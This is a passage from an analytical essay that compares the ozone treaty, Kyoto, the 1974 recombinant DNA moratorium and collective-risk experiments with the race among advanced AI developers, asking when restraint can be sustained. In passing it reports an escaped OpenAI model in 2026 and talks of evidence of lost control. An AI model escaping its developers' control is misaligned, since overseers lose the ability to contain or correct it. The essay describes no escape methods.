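Many other countries had less to gain than the United States, but the treaty brought them in through payments and trade restrictions (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). Rich members paid for poor ones to comply, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. The treaty also banned trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and products containing them.

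The trade ban puts more pressure on countries outside the treaty as more countries join. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 5, and being cut off from the entire world market would cost it 10. If the treaty's members make up 30% of the market, staying out costs the country only 3, so it stays out. If they make up 70%, staying out costs 7, so it joins. In this example, every country joins once members make up more than half the market, but all stay out if few are expected to join. Members never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because, without the ban, factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold their CFCs back to members.

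Sunstein says that ozone was never a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States and several other countries gained by cutting back no matter what the rest did. In the earlier article *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) lists ozone among problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that trade sanctions can make joining a treaty more like an assurance game. Both are probably right, but about different countries. Self-interest was enough to get the United States started, but Britain had to be persuaded, and India and China wanted money.

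Members can also detect cheating, but slowly. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. The six-year lag did little harm to the treaty because the damage it addresses is slow, but such a lag would be far too long for AI, where the leading developers are often only months apart.

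### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries. The United States, which had led the way on ozone, refused to ratify it. An influential estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the likely cost to the United States at $325 billion, roughly fifteen times the estimate for the Montreal Protocol. The estimates ranged from $91 billion with worldwide trading of emission permits to $852 billion with no effective trading. Sunstein reports that prominent analyses expected the costs to America to far exceed the benefits, even if every other member complied.

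Other countries accepted Kyoto partly because it required little of them. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level when they had already fallen to 70% of that level, and it could sell the difference. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 8% after the collapse of East German industry had already cut them by 10%. China and India joined without having to cut their emissions at all.

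Canada did accept a real limit, but published figures showed that its emissions were about 30% above it by 2005. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to join. Barrett calls this a "phantom" penalty. Better monitoring of AI companies would be just as ineffective if their rivals or governments did not act on the findings.

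The Kyoto Protocol is evidence about what happens when restraint is expensive now and most of the benefit goes to foreigners and later generations. A politician who expects superintelligence to arrive after they leave office faces similar incentives. Kyoto is a poor test of whether people will restrain themselves to survive, because hardly anyone in 1997 expected climate change to kill them.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

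Scientists have also restrained themselves without a treaty. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

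They risked losing some months and letting a rival publish first, but they could continue most of their other research. Waiting protected them and their staff, who would have been the first to catch anything they created, and improved their chances of writing the rules before politicians did. So they had decent selfish reasons to wait, especially if everyone else was waiting too.

The moratorium ended in February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the scientists it funded. The moratorium therefore ended because researchers thought they had found a safe way to continue, which is close to what Bostrom recommends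 for superintelligence. No known epidemic followed, and the institutes soon relaxed the rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the danger had been exaggerated.

Money mattered less in 1974 than it soon would. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, but the first big company in the field, Genentech, was not founded until 1976. A year later, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and started again. Berg later warned in *Nature* that it would be too late for this sort of self-regulation once corporate scientists dominated a field, as they already do in AI.

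Scientists who broke the moratorium would also have struggled to get credit, since they would have had to publish what they had done. This did not deter people who had no wish to publish. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then built a huge secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop them. An AI company doesn't need to publish either, because it can use a secret advance to build its next model.

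### How AI compares

| | Ozone | Climate under Kyoto | Recombinant DNA | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the harm visible? | Yes, especially after 1985 | Only gradually | No | Accidents are, catastrophe is not |
| Did restraint pay for someone acting alone? | Yes, for the United States | Not for the United States | Partly, through a safer laboratory | Usually only for a short delay |
| Was there a substitute? | Yes | Expensive ones | Safer ways to do the same work | For some uses |
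| Could others see cheating? | Yes, after some years | Yes, but with little penalty | Mostly when scientists published | Poorly |

The ozone hole made a distant danger visible before it had killed many people. In 1985 a paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and an agreement followed two years later. AI has also had visible failures in 2026, including OpenAI's escaped model and the break-in at Hugging Face, which led to pauses within weeks. But an escaped model proves only that one company's security failed once, while the measurements over Antarctica showed the damage itself growing year by year.

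The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most shared problems become easier to solve as the damage grows. A fleet that overfishes has less left to catch, so cheating becomes less rewarding. AI does not run out as fish do, its failures can stay hidden, and the race may end in a single round. The essay somewhat overstates how well this works in fishing, since Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 only after the stock had collapsed. It allows that evidence of lost control could turn the AI race into an assurance game by convincing racers that they would not keep the prize. Amodei's change of mind over the past year is an example, though the White House drew a different lesson from the same events.

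On the second test, AI resembles Kyoto more than Montreal. A company that stops removes only the danger it would have added, and it may lose customers to rivals. The exceptions are when a company has a comfortable lead, or when it makes the kind of small commitment to go slower that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found could benefit the company itself.

Substitutes may be the most important difference between ozone and AI. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists the availability of reasonable substitutes as one reason the ozone problem was easier than it first appears. Replacement chemicals kept food cold as CFCs had, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. Narrow AI can replace general AI in some jobs, but not for a company whose product is an assistant that can do anything, or for a ruler who wants the power that superintelligence might bring.

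A trade penalty could work better for AI than the other comparisons suggest, because the most advanced chips depend on a small number of companies in the United States and allied countries. A treaty could deny chips to countries that refused to join. However, China already faces American chip controls, so it would have less to lose by refusing. An offer to relax the controls might work better, as payments to poor countries did under the Montreal Protocol, but the additional chips would help China race if the agreement failed. It is also unclear who would impose such a penalty on the United States.

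### Paying to avoid a shared loss

There are few historical cases, and researchers cannot rerun them. In experiments they can vary one condition at a time, but their subjects risk losing money rather than their lives.

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), the biologist Manfred Milinski and co-authors put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The group's target was €120, so a fair share was €20 each. If the group reached the target, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they all lost that money with a probability that the experimenters varied.

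| Chance of losing the rest | Each keeps if all pay a fair share | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% made sense, because students who paid nothing could expect to keep more. At 50%, the two choices were worth the same on average. But at 90%, half the groups still failed, even though everyone would have been five times better off if their group succeeded than if nobody paid. The students could see what others had paid but could not discuss what to do.

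Talking seems to help groups avoid a shared loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let groups of ten students propose a target and announce what they would each give, with nothing binding them. When the students knew exactly how much they needed, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one student in each, just 2 of the 200 in total, gave much less than promised.

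Groups can also recover from an unfair start if they can talk. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer forced three players to pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing, which left the second group richer. When the players then made their own choices without communicating, the richer ones went on paying less. When players could announce their plans, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor believed them, and many more groups succeeded. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement between a leading AI developer and one that is behind, although the rich players had no reason to fear that the poor ones would overtake them.

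### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg then repeated the experiment with another 20 groups, but told them only that the amount they needed was between 100 and 200 poker chips, with every amount equally likely, instead of exactly 150. None of these groups avoided the loss.

The payoffs explain why. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at 10 cents each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip anyone bought earned each student 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, each student lost €15. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, students who each bought 15 would finish with €32.50. A student who bought none would save €6 but trigger the €15 loss, so nobody gained by cheating.

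With an unknown threshold, each chip beyond 100 reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. The chip also earns the buyer 5 cents, so the buyer gets 20 cents for a chip that costs €1, while the whole group gets €2. If all ten students bought every chip they could, they would be safe and have €30 each, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. But each could then gain €8 by not buying their ten expensive chips. The uncertainty has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though all the students want to avoid the disaster.

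Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty people can cope with. Hurlstone and colleagues give the results, which match the payoffs well:

| Where the threshold could be | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05, if it completes the total | 80% |
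| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Cooperation collapsed where a chip became worth less to its buyer than it cost. By this calculation, the boundary between cooperation and collapse spans a range of about 16 chips.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. When students knew the threshold but not whether they would lose €10 or €20, all ten groups succeeded. So AI developers may not need to agree on whether a catastrophe would kill everyone or only ruin them. Knowing which model would be too dangerous to build matters more. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies know this, but real developers often don't.

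Students were also much more likely to break their pledges when they did not know the threshold. When they knew it, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When they knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss, 75% gave less than they had pledged, and when they were unsure only of the threshold, 82% did. In this last version, the average proposal was 166 chips and the average pledges added up to 158, but groups gave only 77. All the students came from the same university, so differences in character are unlikely to explain the results. The calls for slower AI in 2026 could likewise be sincere and still lead to much less restraint than the people making them propose. Barrett later tried a game modelled on the Paris Agreement, in which countries set their own climate pledges. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, he said that the agreement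 does not give countries the assurance they need.

### Whether a warning would help

A warning that the danger is near might restore cooperation by reducing the uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this on 240 people at an Australian university, using a version of Milinski's game in which a group that missed its target lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew the target was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game some of these received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

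| What groups knew by the end | Average paid by a group | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 exactly | $119 | 90% |
| $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |
| $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |

The vaguer warning had no effect. The precise one increased payments, but with only ten groups in each condition, the higher success rate could be due to chance.

Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid enough to remove the danger completely, although about $2 more from each player would have done so. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that selfish players would stop at about $125, which leaves a 30% chance of disaster, and the real groups stopped almost exactly there. A warning could therefore make AI companies more careful and still leave a large risk that none of them finds worthwhile to remove.

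The groups with no warning paid $101 in total, far more than the theory's prediction of about $11 for selfish players. Many people will evidently pay something to protect a group even when doing so isn't in their own interest, though in this case they usually didn't pay enough.

### What small stakes leave out

The students in these experiments stood to lose only small sums, and larger stakes could change the result. If each student in the game with 100 to 200 chips stood to lose €150 instead of €15, one more chip would be worth €1.55 to its buyer, and selfish students would have reason to buy it despite the uncertainty. Someone who values their life at millions of dollars might therefore tolerate much more uncertainty about the threshold than a student with €31.

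But the cost of restraint also grows outside the laboratory. An AI company may have to give up billions of dollars to reduce the risk slightly, and the executives who decide can lose their jobs. The result depends on how this cost compares with the loss from a disaster, and the experiments don't measure that ratio for AI. The number of players also matters. If two students played the game instead of ten, and the range shrank in proportion to 20 to 40 chips, one more chip would be worth 80 cents to its buyer instead of 20. That is still too little to justify buying it, but the gap is much smaller, and only a few companies are at the frontier of AI.

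These games also have no winner. A student who pays less ends up a few euros richer but gains no lasting power over the others. The experiments therefore test whether people can avoid a shared loss when there is no prize for winning, which makes failures in them more worrying for AI and successes less reassuring. Uncertainty about who can win is a separate factor, and in some models it makes a race safer.

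Some newer experiments include the prize, so they can show effects that shared-loss games cannot. In the 2026 AI race experiment, for example, people who fell behind were more reckless. Role-playing exercises add politics. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the governments and companies developing advanced AI, while a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), drawing on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 of these games, report that teams repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

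The 43 games were not a controlled experiment. The facilitators had views about AI races before the games began, and they decided during each game how dangerous the technology was.

The players in all these studies also act for themselves. A student who gives up €6 doesn't have to justify it to shareholders, and one who breaks a promise to nine strangers can leave without being identified. The heads of the leading AI companies know one another and will have to deal with one another again, which should make them more trustworthy than the students. But their investors and employees would lose money if they wrongly trusted a rival.
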